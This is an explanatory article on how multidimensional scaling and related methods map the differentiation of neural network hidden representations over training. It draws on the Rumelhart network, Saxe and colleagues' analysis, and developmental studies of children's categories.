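# Multidimensional scaling of neural network representations over training

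## What does it mean for a network's representations to differentiate?

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) is a family of methods that turn a table of distances into a map. Given only the distances between pairs of cities, for example, MDS places the cities on a sheet of paper so that the distances on the paper match the table as closely as possible. Researchers also apply MDS to artificial neural networks, which are programs made of simple numerical units joined by weighted connections that learn from examples by changing the weights. Here the map shows items the network learns about, such as animals, images or words, and the table records how much the network's internal responses differ for each pair of items. Repeating the measurement during training produces a series of maps in which items that start close together move apart.

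On the best-known maps of this kind, the items separate first into broad groups (animals and plants), then into narrower groups (birds and fish), and finally into individual items. This order is called progressive differentiation.

### A network with four items

A very small network is enough to explain the terms. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) uses an example with four items and five properties. The items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The two animals can move. Each item also has one property that the others lack: the canary can fly, the salmon can swim, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. The network receives an item and has to produce its properties.

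Its units form three layers. The simplest kind of input layer has one unit per item, so presenting the canary means setting the canary unit to 1 and the other three to 0. The output layer has one unit per property, and the correct output for the canary is 1 for "move" and "fly" and 0 for the rest. The layer between them is called the hidden layer because it corresponds to neither the input nor the output. The training data specify the inputs and the correct outputs, but not the activations of the hidden units.

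Each hidden unit multiplies every input by the weight on its connection and adds up the results. When only the canary unit is switched on, each sum equals the weight from the canary unit to that hidden unit. If the weights to two hidden units are 1.0 and 0.5, the canary produces the list (1.0, 0.5). An item's *hidden representation* is the list of activation values it produces in one internal layer. The output units then form weighted sums of these values. Most networks in practical use also pass each sum through a curve that bends or limits it, and their hidden representations may be lists of thousands of numbers.

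Training starts from small random weights. In this network that makes every hidden representation a list of numbers near zero, and the outputs for all four items are near zero too. When the canary comes up, "move" and "fly" are therefore each about 1 too low. The learning rule nudges every weight in the direction that most quickly reduces the squared error, the sum of the squared gaps between correct and actual outputs:

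- A weight from a hidden unit to a property changes by the error on that property, times the hidden unit's activation, times a small constant called the learning rate.
- A weight from the canary unit to a hidden unit changes by the errors on all five properties, each multiplied by the weight from that hidden unit to that property, then added up and multiplied by the learning rate.

A training step on the canary moves only the canary's hidden representation, because the other three input units are at 0 and their weights don't change. But all the items share the weights from the hidden layer to the properties, so what the network learns about the canary changes its predictions for the salmon, and therefore the next correction it makes when trained on the salmon. In an earlier paper, *Learning hierarchical category structure in deep neural networks* (2013), the same three researchers, Saxe,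 McClelland and Ganguli, treat this coupling as the hidden layer's essential contribution. It lets items with similar hidden representations share knowledge. If items were connected directly to properties, the network would learn each item-property pair independently.

An epoch is one pass through all the training examples, and even a small network may need thousands of epochs. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the network at one moment of training. To get the hidden representations at a checkpoint, a researcher holds the weights fixed, presents each item once and records the values of the hidden units. In *Semantic Cognition*, the book that much of the later work builds on, Rogers and McClelland (2003) did this for eight plants and animals at several points in training, recording one hidden layer. If two groups of items separate between one checkpoint and the next, the researcher cannot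 tell which separated first.

### Why distances and not single units

Two networks can do the same job with very different hidden units, which is a problem for reading these lists one unit at a time to see what each unit responds to. Suppose one network ends its training with these hidden representations: canary (1.0, 0.5), salmon (1.0, −0.5), oak (−1.0, 0.5). A second network, which started from different random weights, ends with canary (0.2, 1.1), salmon (1.0, 0.5), oak (−1.0, −0.5). In the first network, the first unit has the same value for both animals and a different value for the oak, and the second unit separates the canary from the salmon. In the second network, both units mix these two contrasts, and the salmon has the same list that the canary had in the first network.

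The distances are nevertheless the same. The straight-line (Euclidean) distance between two lists is the square root of the sum of the squared differences at each unit. In both networks, canary and salmon are 1.0 apart, and canary and oak are 2.0 apart. The second set of points is the first set rotated by about 53 degrees, and the two networks make identical predictions if the second network's output weights undo the rotation.

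Trained networks do behave like this, within limits. Saxe and colleagues trained pairs of networks on the same data. When both started from small random weights, their individual units ended up different, but their tables of similarity between items were nearly identical. When both started from large random weights, the similarity tables differed too, even though the two networks had learned the same mapping from items to properties. The pattern of distances between items is therefore more stable to study than individual units, but it depends on the initial weights as well as the task.

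*Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013), a review of such methods in brain research, treats each unit or neuron as one axis of a space and each pattern of activity as a point in it. The table of distances between every pair of points is called the *dissimilarity matrix*. It has a row and a column for each item, zeros down the diagonal (an item is at no distance from itself) and the same values above the diagonal as below, so four items give six distinct distances and eight items give 28. Because the rows and columns stand for items and not for units, a researcher can compare the matrices of two networks, or of a network and a brain region, without matching the units of one to the units of the other.

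Euclidean distance doubles if every activation value doubles, but correlation distance (one minus the correlation between the two lists of values) doesn't change. Correlation distance therefore can't detect whether representations spread out uniformly during training. Rogers and McClelland used Euclidean distance, and the figures below are based on it too.

### Three ways for distances to change

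Progressive differentiation is a claim about the order in which distances between representations grow during training. We can track this order by recomputing the dissimilarity matrix at each checkpoint. The distances between members of different broad groups come close to their final size while the distances within those groups are still small. The same then happens one level down, and so on until single items are separated from one another. Two other kinds of change are easy to mistake for this pattern.

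To show the difference, we can add a robin to the four items, which gives three levels of comparison: two birds, a bird and a fish, and an animal and a plant. The distances are invented, and each cell lists them at four checkpoints, from early to late.

| What happens | Canary–robin | Canary–salmon | Canary–oak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive differentiation | 0.1 → 0.1 → 0.2 → 0.8 | 0.1 → 0.2 → 1.5 → 1.6 | 0.1 → 2.0 → 2.3 → 2.4 |
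| All distances grow at the same rate | 0.1 → 0.3 → 0.5 → 0.8 | 0.2 → 0.6 → 1.0 → 1.6 | 0.3 → 0.9 → 1.5 → 2.4 |
| Two groups tighten | 0.9 → 0.6 → 0.3 → 0.1 | 1.0 → 0.7 → 0.4 → 0.1 | 2.4 → 2.4 → 2.4 → 2.4 |

Progressive differentiation and uniform growth end with the same three distances, so we can distinguish them only by how those distances change during training. Under uniform growth, the arrangement keeps its shape as it grows, so the oak is always 1.5 times as far from the canary as the salmon is. Under progressive differentiation, that ratio starts at 1, rises to 10 and then falls to 1.5.

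The ratio is worth checking because uniform growth can look like progressive differentiation. If a reader counts two items as separate once they are 0.8 apart, then under uniform growth the canary separates from the oak at the second checkpoint, from the salmon at the third and from the robin at the fourth. Progressive differentiation gives the same sequence. Pairs that end up far apart cross any fixed threshold early, even if the proportions of the arrangement never change.

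Uniform growth is possible. Saxe and colleagues show that, without its hidden layer, their network learns all distinctions at essentially the same time. If its weights start near zero, the distances between its predictions for different items all grow by about the same factor. Because the three-layer network behaves differently, its order of splitting needs explaining.

In tightening, the animals and the plants are separate from the beginning, and the members of each group move closer together during training, so there are two groups at both the first checkpoint and the last. Kriegeskorte and Kievit draw several hypothetical arrangements, two of which could serve as the start and end of this process. The first has two clusters whose members are all distinct, and in the second, members of the same category are indistinguishable. Both tightening and differentiation make clusters look crisper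 on a map, which is probably why people confuse them. But tightening removes the difference between a canary and a robin, whereas differentiation eventually creates it. A network could well do some of each, particularly if its task rewards telling animals from plants and nothing finer.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea of differentiation comes from the study of children and predates the maps of network representations. In work published in 1979 and described by Rogers and McClelland, Frank Keil asked children from kindergarten to sixth grade to judge whether statements were silly, such as that a pig could be sorry or a rock could be an hour long. He drew a tree for each child, placing two things on the same branch if the child accepted the same statements about both. Older children's trees had more branches, as if broad divisions came first and were later split into finer ones. In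 1993 Jean Mandler and Laraine McDonough found something similar in infants. After handling a series of toy birds, nine-month-olds preferred a toy plane to a new bird, which suggests that they had noticed the change of category. Infants did not show a comparable preference for finer contrasts, such as dogs versus horses, until 12 months. The review *The development of categorisation and conceptual thinking in early childhood* reports that even two-month-olds can form a category of mammals that excludes furniture, but that they did not form one of cats that excludes other animals.

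Psychologists have argued over these results from the start. Animals look more like each other than like planes or chairs, so the infants may have been responding only to appearance. Sabina Pauen tried to rule this out by using toy animals and toy furniture that raters had judged more alike across the two categories than within them. Infants of 10 and 11 months still separated the categories, but only the 11-month-olds showed a significant sign of separating individual kinds.

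O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, analyzed brain scans of 101 awake two-month-olds looking at pictures from 12 categories. Activity in the high-level visual cortex already reflected individual categories, such as cat, tree and shopping cart, and reflected the division between animate and inanimate things to a similar degree. The correlation between the activity patterns and the animate-inanimate division then rose from 0.20 at two months to 0.55 at nine months. Both levels were present at the earliest age measured, so the scans cannot show which came first, but they do not support the simple view that two-month-olds have only broad categories. The claim about networks does not depend on the answer, because a researcher can examine a network from its first training step.

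### What the plot looks like

An MDS plot over training shows each item as a line through its positions at successive checkpoints. In Rogers and McClelland's published plot, eight lines start close together near the middle and soon divide into two bundles, plants and animals. Each bundle later splits again, the plants into trees and flowers and the animals into birds and fish, and the individual lines separate near the end. Under uniform growth, the lines would share no path, and each would run straight from the middle to its final position. Rogers and McClelland asked why the lines branch instead.

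In the four-item network, a fork between animals and plants means that the canary and the salmon produce similar lists of hidden values, and that these lists have moved away from those of the oak and the rose. The only thing the canary and the salmon have in common in this network is that they can move. The network has no unit for "animal" and never receives the word, so the category name comes from the person who labels the plot. A fork therefore doesn't necessarily mark the moment when the network acquires a concept, such as "animal" at the first fork or "bird" at the next.

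Any hierarchy in the small network lies in the distances between its hidden representations. The network does not store a taxonomy like those proposed in older theories of memory, where a node for "bird" is linked to a node for "animal" and facts about all animals are stored at the higher node. A two-dimensional plot only approximates the distances between representations, because Rogers and McClelland's network used eight numbers to represent each item.

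## How does multidimensional scaling turn a training history into a picture?

At each checkpoint, a researcher can record the distance between every pair of items in a table. To draw branching lines from these tables, MDS must turn the distances into positions on a page. MDS has several versions, which can give different pictures of the same network. *Classical MDS* is the easiest to follow, because a reader can work through a small table by hand.

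### Classical MDS on four items

Saxe and colleagues ran one of their simulations on a table of seven properties and four items, which we can call canary, salmon, oak and rose. All four items share one property, the two animals share another, the two plants share a third, and each item has one property of its own. MDS works the same way on any lists of numbers, so these property lists can stand in for hidden representations, and the distances between them are easy to count. The canary and the salmon differ on two properties, the ones unique to each, so their squared Euclidean distance is 2. The canary and the oak differ on four, because the property shared by the animals and the one shared by the plants also separate them. Likewise, the squared distance is 2 between the two plants and 4 between any animal and any plant.

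Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in Multidimensional Scaling and Local Kernel Methods*, set out the procedure in matrix form. With the squaring as a step of its own, it goes as follows:

1. Square every distance in the dissimilarity matrix. The squared table, D², has the entries 0, 2 and 4.
2. Double-center the squared distances. From each entry, subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, add the mean of the whole table, and multiply by −½. In symbols, S = −½HD²H, where H is the matrix that subtracts the mean.
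3. Find the eigenvectors of S. An eigenvector is a list with one number per item that keeps its proportions when S multiplies it. The result is the same list times a constant, the eigenvalue.
4. Scale each eigenvector to length 1 and multiply it by the square root of its eigenvalue. Its numbers are now the items' coordinates along one axis of the map.

In the four-item table, every row and column has a mean of 2.5, and so does the whole table. Double-centering therefore turns each 2 into −½ × (2 − 2.5 − 2.5 + 2.5) = 0.25, each 0 on the diagonal into 1.25, and each 4 into −0.75.

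The second step follows from the geometry. The dot product of two points is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. The squared distance between two points is the sum of their squared lengths minus twice their dot product. If the origin lies at the center of all the items, subtracting the row and column means removes the squared lengths, and multiplying by −½ leaves the dot product. S is therefore a table of dot products, which is enough to recover the positions. Its diagonal gives each item's squared distance from the center, which is 1.25 here.

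The list (1, 1, −1, −1), which contrasts the animals with the plants, is an eigenvector of S. The canary's row of S is (1.25, 0.25, −0.75, −0.75). Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives 1.25 + 0.25 + 0.75 + 0.75 = 3, and the other rows give 3, −3 and −3. Multiplying by S triples the list, so its eigenvalue is 3. The lists (1, −1, 0, 0), which contrasts the canary with the salmon, and (0, 0, 1, −1), which contrasts the oak with the rose, each have an eigenvalue of 1. The list (1, 1, 1, 1) has an eigenvalue of 0 because centering removes whatever all the items have in common.

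After scaling, the animals are at 0.87 and the plants at −0.87 on the animal–plant axis. The canary and the salmon are at 0.71 and −0.71 on a second axis, where both plants are at 0. The oak and the rose are at 0.71 and −0.71 on a third, where both animals are at 0. Together, the three axes reproduce every distance exactly. For example, the canary and the oak differ by 1.73, 0.71 and 0.71 along the three axes, and the squares of these differences add up to 4, the squared distance between them.

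### What a flat map leaves out

A page has only two dimensions, so a flat map can show only two of the three axes. Each eigenvalue is the sum of the squared coordinates along its axis, so it measures how much the items vary in that direction. The eigenvalues are 3, 1 and 1, so a map that uses the first axis and one of the others keeps 4/5, or 80%, of the variance.

The animal–plant axis clearly belongs on the map, but the other two axes have equal eigenvalues, so the procedure gives no reason to prefer either. If the map keeps the canary–salmon axis, its points form a triangle, with the canary and the salmon 1.41 apart and the oak and the rose at the same point. A reader who saw this triangle in a series of training maps would wrongly conclude that the network had not yet distinguished an oak from a rose.

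When two eigenvalues are equal, any perpendicular mixture of their eigenvectors is also valid. The list (1, −1, 1, −1) mixes the two contrasts equally and gives a rectangle, with the canary at (0.87, 0.5), the salmon at (0.87, −0.5), the oak at (−0.87, 0.5) and the rose at (−0.87, −0.5). On this map the canary is 1.73 from the oak and 2.0 from the rose, although both true distances are 2. The map therefore wrongly suggests that the canary is more similar to the oak. The equally valid mixture (1, −1, −1, 1) swaps the oak and the rose, which puts the canary closer to the rose.

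No flat map can get all six distances right. If the canary and the salmon were each 2 from both the oak and the rose, and no two items shared a point, the four items would form a rhombus with sides of 2. The squares of a rhombus's diagonals add up to four times the square of its side, or 16 here. But the diagonals are the canary–salmon and oak–rose distances, whose squares add up to 4.

The figure is 80% for both the triangle and the rectangle, so a reader can't use it to work out which distances to distrust. Exact ties between eigenvalues are probably rare in trained networks, but two contrasts at the same level of a hierarchy can easily have similar eigenvalues. A small change in the network can then change which contrast appears on the map.

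### Why classical MDS gives the same map as PCA

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. It usually starts from the table of activations, with a row for each item and a column for each hidden unit, whereas classical MDS needs only the distances between items. With Euclidean distances, the two give the same map, as the review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) notes.

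To prove this, let X be the table of activations after subtracting each unit's mean, and let Xᵀ be the same table with rows and columns exchanged. Classical MDS finds the eigenvectors of XXᵀ, which has a row and a column for each item and is the matrix S from above. PCA finds the eigenvectors of XᵀX, which has a row and a column for each unit. Suppose u is an eigenvector of XXᵀ with length 1 and eigenvalue λ, so that XXᵀu = λu. Multiplying both sides by Xᵀ gives XᵀX(Xᵀu) = λ(Xᵀu), so Xᵀu is an eigenvector of the PCA matrix with the same eigenvalue. Xᵀu has length √λ, so we divide it by √λ to give it length 1. Projecting the items onto the resulting vector gives XXᵀu/√λ = √λ u, which are the coordinates from step 4.

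A researcher can therefore choose the smaller table. For eight items and 1,000 hidden units, the item table has 64 entries and the unit table has a million. For 100,000 points and 1,000 units, the unit table is far smaller.

### Metric and nonmetric MDS

Classical MDS projects the items onto a plane, and a projection can shorten distances but never lengthen them. *Metric MDS* instead moves the points around freely until the distances on the map fit the original ones as closely as possible. The measure of misfit is called *stress*. *Pattern Search Multidimensional Scaling* (2018) gives a version with weights, which for a sum over all pairs of items comes to:

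stress = Σ wᵢⱼ (δᵢⱼ − dᵢⱼ)²

Here δᵢⱼ is the original distance between items i and j, and dᵢⱼ is their distance on the map. The weight wᵢⱼ is usually 1, and a weight of 0 leaves a pair out. Some programs divide the sum by the sum of the squared original distances, so that stress doesn't depend on the units of measurement.

With all weights at 1, stress separates the two flat maps that classical MDS treats as equally good:

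| | True distance | Triangle (classical) | Rectangle (classical) | Adjusted rectangle (metric) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary–salmon | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 1.28 |
| Oak–rose | 1.41 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.28 |
| Canary–oak | 2.00 | 1.87 | 1.73 | 1.82 |
| Canary–rose | 2.00 | 1.87 | 2.00 | 2.22 |
| Stress over all six pairs | 0 | 2.07 | 0.49 | 0.20 |

The triangle has high stress because one of its distances is completely wrong. The adjusted rectangle has lower stress than either classical map, partly because metric MDS can make the canary–rose distance too long. Metric MDS spreads the error more evenly but doesn't remove it, since the canary is still closer to the oak than to the rose.

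SMACOF, a common method for minimizing stress, starts from some arrangement of the points and improves it step by step, because no eigenvalue calculation gives the minimum. At each step it replaces the stress formula with a simpler function that is never lower than stress and equals it at the current arrangement, then moves the points to that function's minimum. Stress therefore never rises. The procedure can still stop at an arrangement that no small change would improve but a larger one could, so it is sensible to run it from several starting arrangements and keep the result with the lowest stress.

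*Nonmetric MDS* uses only the order of the distances. Metric MDS also uses their differences and ratios, according to *Generalizing Psychological Similarity Spaces to Unseen Stimuli* (2019). *A comparison of two techniques for bibliometric mapping* (2010) distinguishes three types of MDS by how they may transform the original numbers before fitting them. Ratio MDS can only multiply them by a constant, interval MDS can also add a constant, and ordinal (nonmetric) MDS can apply any transformation that preserves their order. Ordinal MDS alternates between adjusting the target distances without changing their order and moving the points to fit them.

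Such freedom makes sense for human ratings, where a dissimilarity of 6 may not mean twice as much as a 3. For a training history, it can discard evidence of how relative distances changed. In the earlier invented figures for progressive differentiation, the robin is closest to the canary, then the salmon, then the oak at both the second and fourth checkpoints. Based on these distances alone, separate nonmetric maps of the two checkpoints could look identical, even though the oak is 10 times as far from the robin as the salmon is at the second checkpoint and only 1.5 times as far at the fourth. In the four-item example, a nonmetric map could even put both animals on one point and both plants on another, since every distance within a pair would still be smaller than every distance between pairs.

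### Choosing the distance

The results of all three versions of MDS depend on the distances they start from. Besides Euclidean and correlation distance, one can use cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two lists. Cosine distance stays the same when every value in a list is multiplied by the same positive number. So does correlation distance, which also stays the same when a constant is added to every value, because it subtracts each list's mean before comparing directions.

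The three measures can disagree completely. The table compares the list (1, 2, 3) with three others:

| Compared with (1, 2, 3) | Euclidean | Cosine | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4, 6) | 3.74 | 0 | 0 |
| (11, 12, 13) | 17.32 | 0.05 | 0 |
| (3, 2, 1) | 2.83 | 0.29 | 2 |

(3, 2, 1) is the nearest of the three by Euclidean distance but the farthest by correlation distance, at the maximum possible value.

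The choice between Euclidean and cosine distance matters most at the start of training. With small random weights, the items start in a tight bundle near zero on a Euclidean map. But their directions are random, and random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the cosine distances between items start close to 1. When the network learns what the canary and the salmon have in common, their representations turn toward the same direction and the cosine distance between them falls. A Euclidean map would show two bundles splitting apart, while a cosine map could show scattered items gathering into groups. Neither map is wrong, but cosine distance hides much of the growth that matters for progressive differentiation.

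Researchers who compare concepts in a finished network may have good reason to ignore vector length. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), for example, defines distance as one minus similarity. It uses MDS to reduce a language model's concept representations to 64 dimensions, then uses t-SNE to produce the final two-dimensional layout.

Classical MDS also cannot always turn cosine distances into coordinates. The lists (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine distance of 0.29, and so do (1, 1) and (0, 1), but (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a distance of 1. Going from one to the other via (1, 1) would be shorter than going directly, which is impossible on any map. Classical MDS then produces a negative eigenvalue, which has no real square root, so there are no ordinary coordinates to plot. One solution is to scale every list to length 1 first. The squared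 Euclidean distances between the scaled lists equal twice the cosine distances, and classical MDS can use them without squaring again.

### One map for the whole of training

Everything so far applies to a single checkpoint. The most direct way to add time is a *joint embedding*, which treats each item at each checkpoint as a separate point and places all the points in one calculation. The canary at checkpoint 3 and the canary at checkpoint 4 are two points, and a line between them shows how the canary's representation moved. The table must include distances across time, such as the distance from the canary at checkpoint 3 to the oak at checkpoint 7. These distances are meaningful only within a single network, because the hidden units are the same at every checkpoint.

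The table grows quickly with the number of items and checkpoints. Eight items at 10 checkpoints give 80 points and 3,160 pairs, while 1,000 items at 100 checkpoints give 100,000 points and about 5 billion pairs. Lin, Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2019) considered such a table for brain recordings in *Visualizing Representational Dynamics with Multidimensional Scaling Alignment* and judged that it would take too much computation.

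That judgment is too pessimistic for many networks. With Euclidean distances, PCA gives the same map as classical MDS without computing any pairwise distances. When a researcher needs the full table of distances, 5 billion pairs are feasible. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) mapped 151,407 points, or about 11.5 billion pairs, in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*. They eased the memory problem with software that reads large tables from disk, and noted that a picture needs only the few largest eigenvalues. For metric MDS, de Bodt and colleagues point to a fast approximate algorithm, but they know of no nonmetric program that scales this way.

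### Movement that all items share

Another difficulty with a joint embedding, besides the computation it requires, is that its axes follow the largest variation among all the points, which may come from all the items moving together.

Suppose the four items keep the same arrangement at two checkpoints, but all four move a distance of 2 from the first checkpoint to the second, in a new direction perpendicular to every difference between the items. This is the same as the distance between the canary and the oak. The joint embedding has eight points. Because the arrangement appears twice, the eigenvalues for the contrasts between items double from 3, 1 and 1 to 6, 2 and 2. Along the new direction, each point lies 1 from the common center, which gives an eigenvalue of 8 × 1² = 8.

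The first axis shows the shared movement, and the second shows the animal–plant contrast. On the flat map, the canary and the salmon coincide at both checkpoints, and so do the oak and the rose. The map keeps 78% (14/18) of the variance, but the first axis shows nothing about how the items differ. A shared movement of more than 1 would be enough to occupy the second axis.

Training can easily produce such a movement. In the simulation with seven properties, one property belongs to every item, and learning it pushes all four hidden representations in the same direction. According to Saxe and colleagues' formula for the hidden layer, each item ends up about 1.24 times as far along that shared direction as along the direction that separates animals from plants.

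The effect can be large in brain recordings. In *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, activity that changed over time in the same way under all task conditions made up 65–90% of the signal variance in four sets of recordings. *The Largest Response Component in the Motor Cortex Reflects Movement Timing* reports that the largest component of the motor cortex's response reflects when a movement happens but not which movement it is. These recordings cover seconds of brain activity, not the training of a network, so the percentages don't apply to training.

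Language models provide similar evidence, although it concerns weights and not hidden representations. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examines the readout, the last set of weights in a language model, which has one row for each word or word fragment. Every training example pulls the row for the correct next word toward the current hidden representation and pushes the other rows away from it. As a result, many rows drift in shared directions. He, Shen and colleagues therefore subtracted the mean row at each checkpoint before looking for structure.

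The same correction works for a joint embedding of items. Subtracting the mean hidden representation at each checkpoint leaves every distance between items at that checkpoint unchanged and, in the four-item example, removes the drift completely. *Gesture encoding in human left precentral gyrus neuronal ensembles* gives a formula for splitting up brain activity. Applied to a training history, it would divide each activation value into an overall mean, a part that depends only on the checkpoint, a part that depends only on the item, and a part that depends on the combination of the two. The subtraction removes the first two parts. Differentiation is a change over time in how items differ, so it is in the last part, which remains.

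He and colleagues also rescaled the rows at each checkpoint to remove overall growth. That suited their question, but a map of differentiation rescaled this way would not show the overall growth of the distances. A researcher can report the shared movement separately as a number. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) does this for language models by measuring the distance between their mean hidden representations before and after additional training. It uses PCA only for the pictures.

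### A separate map for each checkpoint

The alternative to a joint embedding is to run MDS on each checkpoint's dissimilarity matrix separately. Shared movement then causes no trouble, because it doesn't change the distances within a checkpoint. For 100 checkpoints of 1,000 items, this requires 100 tables of about 500,000 pairs each, or 50 million pairs instead of 5 billion.

However, the maps aren't aligned with each other, because distances determine a map only up to its position, rotation and reflection. If (1, 1, −1, −1) is an eigenvector, then so is (−1, −1, 1, 1), and a program may return either. The animals can therefore be on the right at one checkpoint and on the left at the next, even if nothing in the network has changed. When two eigenvalues are equal, the corresponding axes can also rotate by any angle. Lines drawn from one map to the next would show these flips and rotations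 as if they were changes in the network.

*Procrustes alignment* fixes this by rotating and reflecting one map to minimize the sum of the squared distances between each item's positions on the two maps. Lin and colleagues used a version that works on a series of maps. It starts with one map as a reference, aligns the others to it and averages them all. The average becomes the new reference, and the procedure repeats until the reference hardly changes.

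Standard Procrustes methods may also stretch or shrink the maps, but Lin and colleagues allowed only rotation and reflection because the size of a map shows how far the representations have moved apart or come together. If four items kept the same arrangement while all their distances doubled, rescaling would make the two maps identical and hide the growth.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on recordings from the temporal cortex of two monkeys looking at 100 images in five categories. The categories separated around 80 milliseconds after an image appeared and were farthest apart at about 150. Faces and fruits separated earlier than places, objects and body parts. Lin and colleagues suggested deep neural networks as a future application. The maps would then show training checkpoints instead of moments after an image appears.

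In a later thesis, *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond*, Lin (2023) describes the two approaches as using different reference frames. A joint embedding shows the points in a fixed frame. Aligned maps use a frame that moves with the whole group, so only changes in the group's internal arrangement remain visible. If a network's representations all rotated together during training, a joint embedding would show every item moving, while aligned maps would show no change.

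It is safer to align the coordinates in all dimensions and then choose one plane for the whole series than to flatten each checkpoint first, because alignment can't restore distances lost in flattening. For example, the map at one checkpoint might be the triangle in which the oak and the rose coincide, and the map at the next might be the equally valid triangle in which the canary and the salmon coincide. No rotation or reflection matches these maps item by item, so the series would show two plants separating while two animals merge, even if none of the original distances had changed.

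The stress formula allows a compromise between the two approaches. In a joint embedding by metric MDS, a researcher could give full weight to pairs within a checkpoint and a small weight to pairs across checkpoints. The cross-checkpoint distances would then keep successive maps in a similar position without much effect on their shape.

### Maps in which each point is a whole network

In some similar-looking pictures of training, each point instead represents a single hidden unit at one moment, as in *Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks* (2019), or a complete network.

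The map by Mao and colleagues is of the second kind. They trained 2,296 configurations of image classifiers, with different architectures, sizes and training methods, and saved each about 70 times during training. Each of the 151,407 points is one saved network, and the distance between two points measures how differently the networks assign probabilities to the same images. Outputs mean the same thing in every network, so they can be compared even when the hidden units don't correspond. Three axes captured 76% of the structure in the distance table. The networks' paths lay close together, which suggests that very different networks pass through similar predictions as they learn. A canary has no position on this map, so a fork would mean that two networks had diverged.

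The distance measure that Mao and colleagues used can also produce axes with negative eigenvalues. They kept these axes because the coordinates then reproduce the distances exactly. The squared difference along such an axis is subtracted from the squared distance, so two points can look far apart in the picture even when the distance between them is zero.

### How checkpoint spacing changes the paths

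A plot of training joins successive checkpoints with lines, so it can't show what happens between them. If the animals and the plants separate suddenly just after one checkpoint, their lines fork at that checkpoint, and the split looks like a steady movement toward the next one. Widely spaced dots can mean that the representations changed quickly or that the researcher saved few checkpoints.

Evenly spaced checkpoints can miss the most interesting period of training. He and colleagues found that the readout of Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints, reorganized between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. In a series of 100 evenly spaced checkpoints, only the first, at 1%, would fall in that window, and a map would join that checkpoint to the starting point with one straight line. Mao and colleagues saved more checkpoints early in training because their networks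 learned fastest then.

The spacing of checkpoints also affects the axes of a joint embedding, because every checkpoint adds points. Suppose the four items from the earlier example, whose arrangement doesn't change, all move together by 2 once, early in training. With five checkpoints before the movement and five after it, the shared movement has an eigenvalue of 40 and the animal–plant contrast has one of 30, so the shared movement is the first axis and the contrast is the second. With the same training history but one checkpoint before the movement and nine after it, the eigenvalue of the shared movement falls to 14.4 while that of the contrast stays at 30, so the order of the two axes is reversed.

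Mao and colleagues avoided part of this problem by replacing training time with a measure of progress. They defined a starting point, at which a network gives every class the same probability, and an end point, at which it gives the correct class a probability of 1. A checkpoint's progress is the position of the nearest point on the shortest path between these two. They then interpolated between checkpoints to compare networks at equal progress. Without this step, two networks that pass through the same predictions at different speeds would appear to differ. However, comparing networks this way hides differences in speed. Mao and colleagues found that larger networks follow a similar path to smaller ones but get further along it with the same number of training updates, a difference that is visible only when training time is included.

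## What did the first plots of this kind show?

The plot with eight branching lines comes from Simulation 3.1 in *Semantic Cognition*. Rogers and McClelland ran it on a small network that the psychologist David Rumelhart had designed in the late 1980s to show that a network could learn the facts in a well-known taxonomy of living things without storing the taxonomy itself. McClelland later noticed that the network's categories split in much the same order as children's did in Keil's studies. In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (1995), McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly used the network mainly to illustrate the benefits of learning slowly from interleaved examples, but they also showed the splitting. Rogers and McClelland repeated that demonstration in Simulation 3.1 and looked for the cause.

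Rogers and McClelland also credit Paul Quinn and Mark Johnson, who got a similar result with other training data. In *The Emergence of Perceptual Category Representations During Early Development*, Quinn and Johnson's models of infant categorization formed global categories such as mammals before basic ones such as cats.

### The Rumelhart network

The network learns to answer questions such as "What can a canary do?" Its input layer has one unit for each of eight items (pine, oak, rose, daisy, robin, canary, sunfish and salmon) and one for each of four relations ("is a", "is", "can" and "has"). To ask what a canary can do, a researcher switches on the canary unit and the "can" unit. The output layer has 36 units, one per property. The correct output is 1 for "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing" and 0 for everything else, including "wings", which answers a "has" question.

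The item units connect only to a layer of eight *representation units*. A second hidden layer combines their values with the relation and passes the result to the properties. The canary therefore produces the same eight values whichever relation is switched on, and these values are the hidden representation that the plots show.

Only one item unit is on at a time, so the inputs for any two items are equally different. Nothing in the input makes a canary more like a robin than like an oak. The properties do, because they come straight from the taxonomy. The table counts how many properties differ between the canary and three other items:

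| Canary compared with | All 36 properties | Without the 15 names |
|---|---|---|
| Robin | 5 | 3 |
| Salmon | 13 | 9 |
| Oak | 18 | 12 |

The names are the answers to "is a" questions, such as "animal", "bird" and "canary". Unlike the four-item network, this one therefore has a unit for "animal" and learns when to switch it on. The last column shows that the other properties have the same hierarchy, so the names are not its only source.

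### Training settings

Eight items and four relations make 32 questions. Rogers and McClelland trained the network on each question once per epoch, in random order, and adjusted its weights after every question to reduce the squared error, with a learning rate of 0.1. Training lasted 3,500 epochs, or 112,000 questions, by which time every output was within 0.1 of its correct value.

These settings come from the 2003 draft of the book, which is unclear about two others. One is the bias, a constant added to a unit's weighted sum before the sum passes through an S-shaped curve. Rogers and McClelland fixed it at −2 so that units would stay mostly off without input. The draft's main text applies this bias to every unit, but its appendix applies it only to the output units. The appendix is probably right, because the representation units started with activations near 0.5. On the standard (logistic)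 curve, a sum of 0 gives an activation of 0.5, while a sum of −2 gives 0.12.

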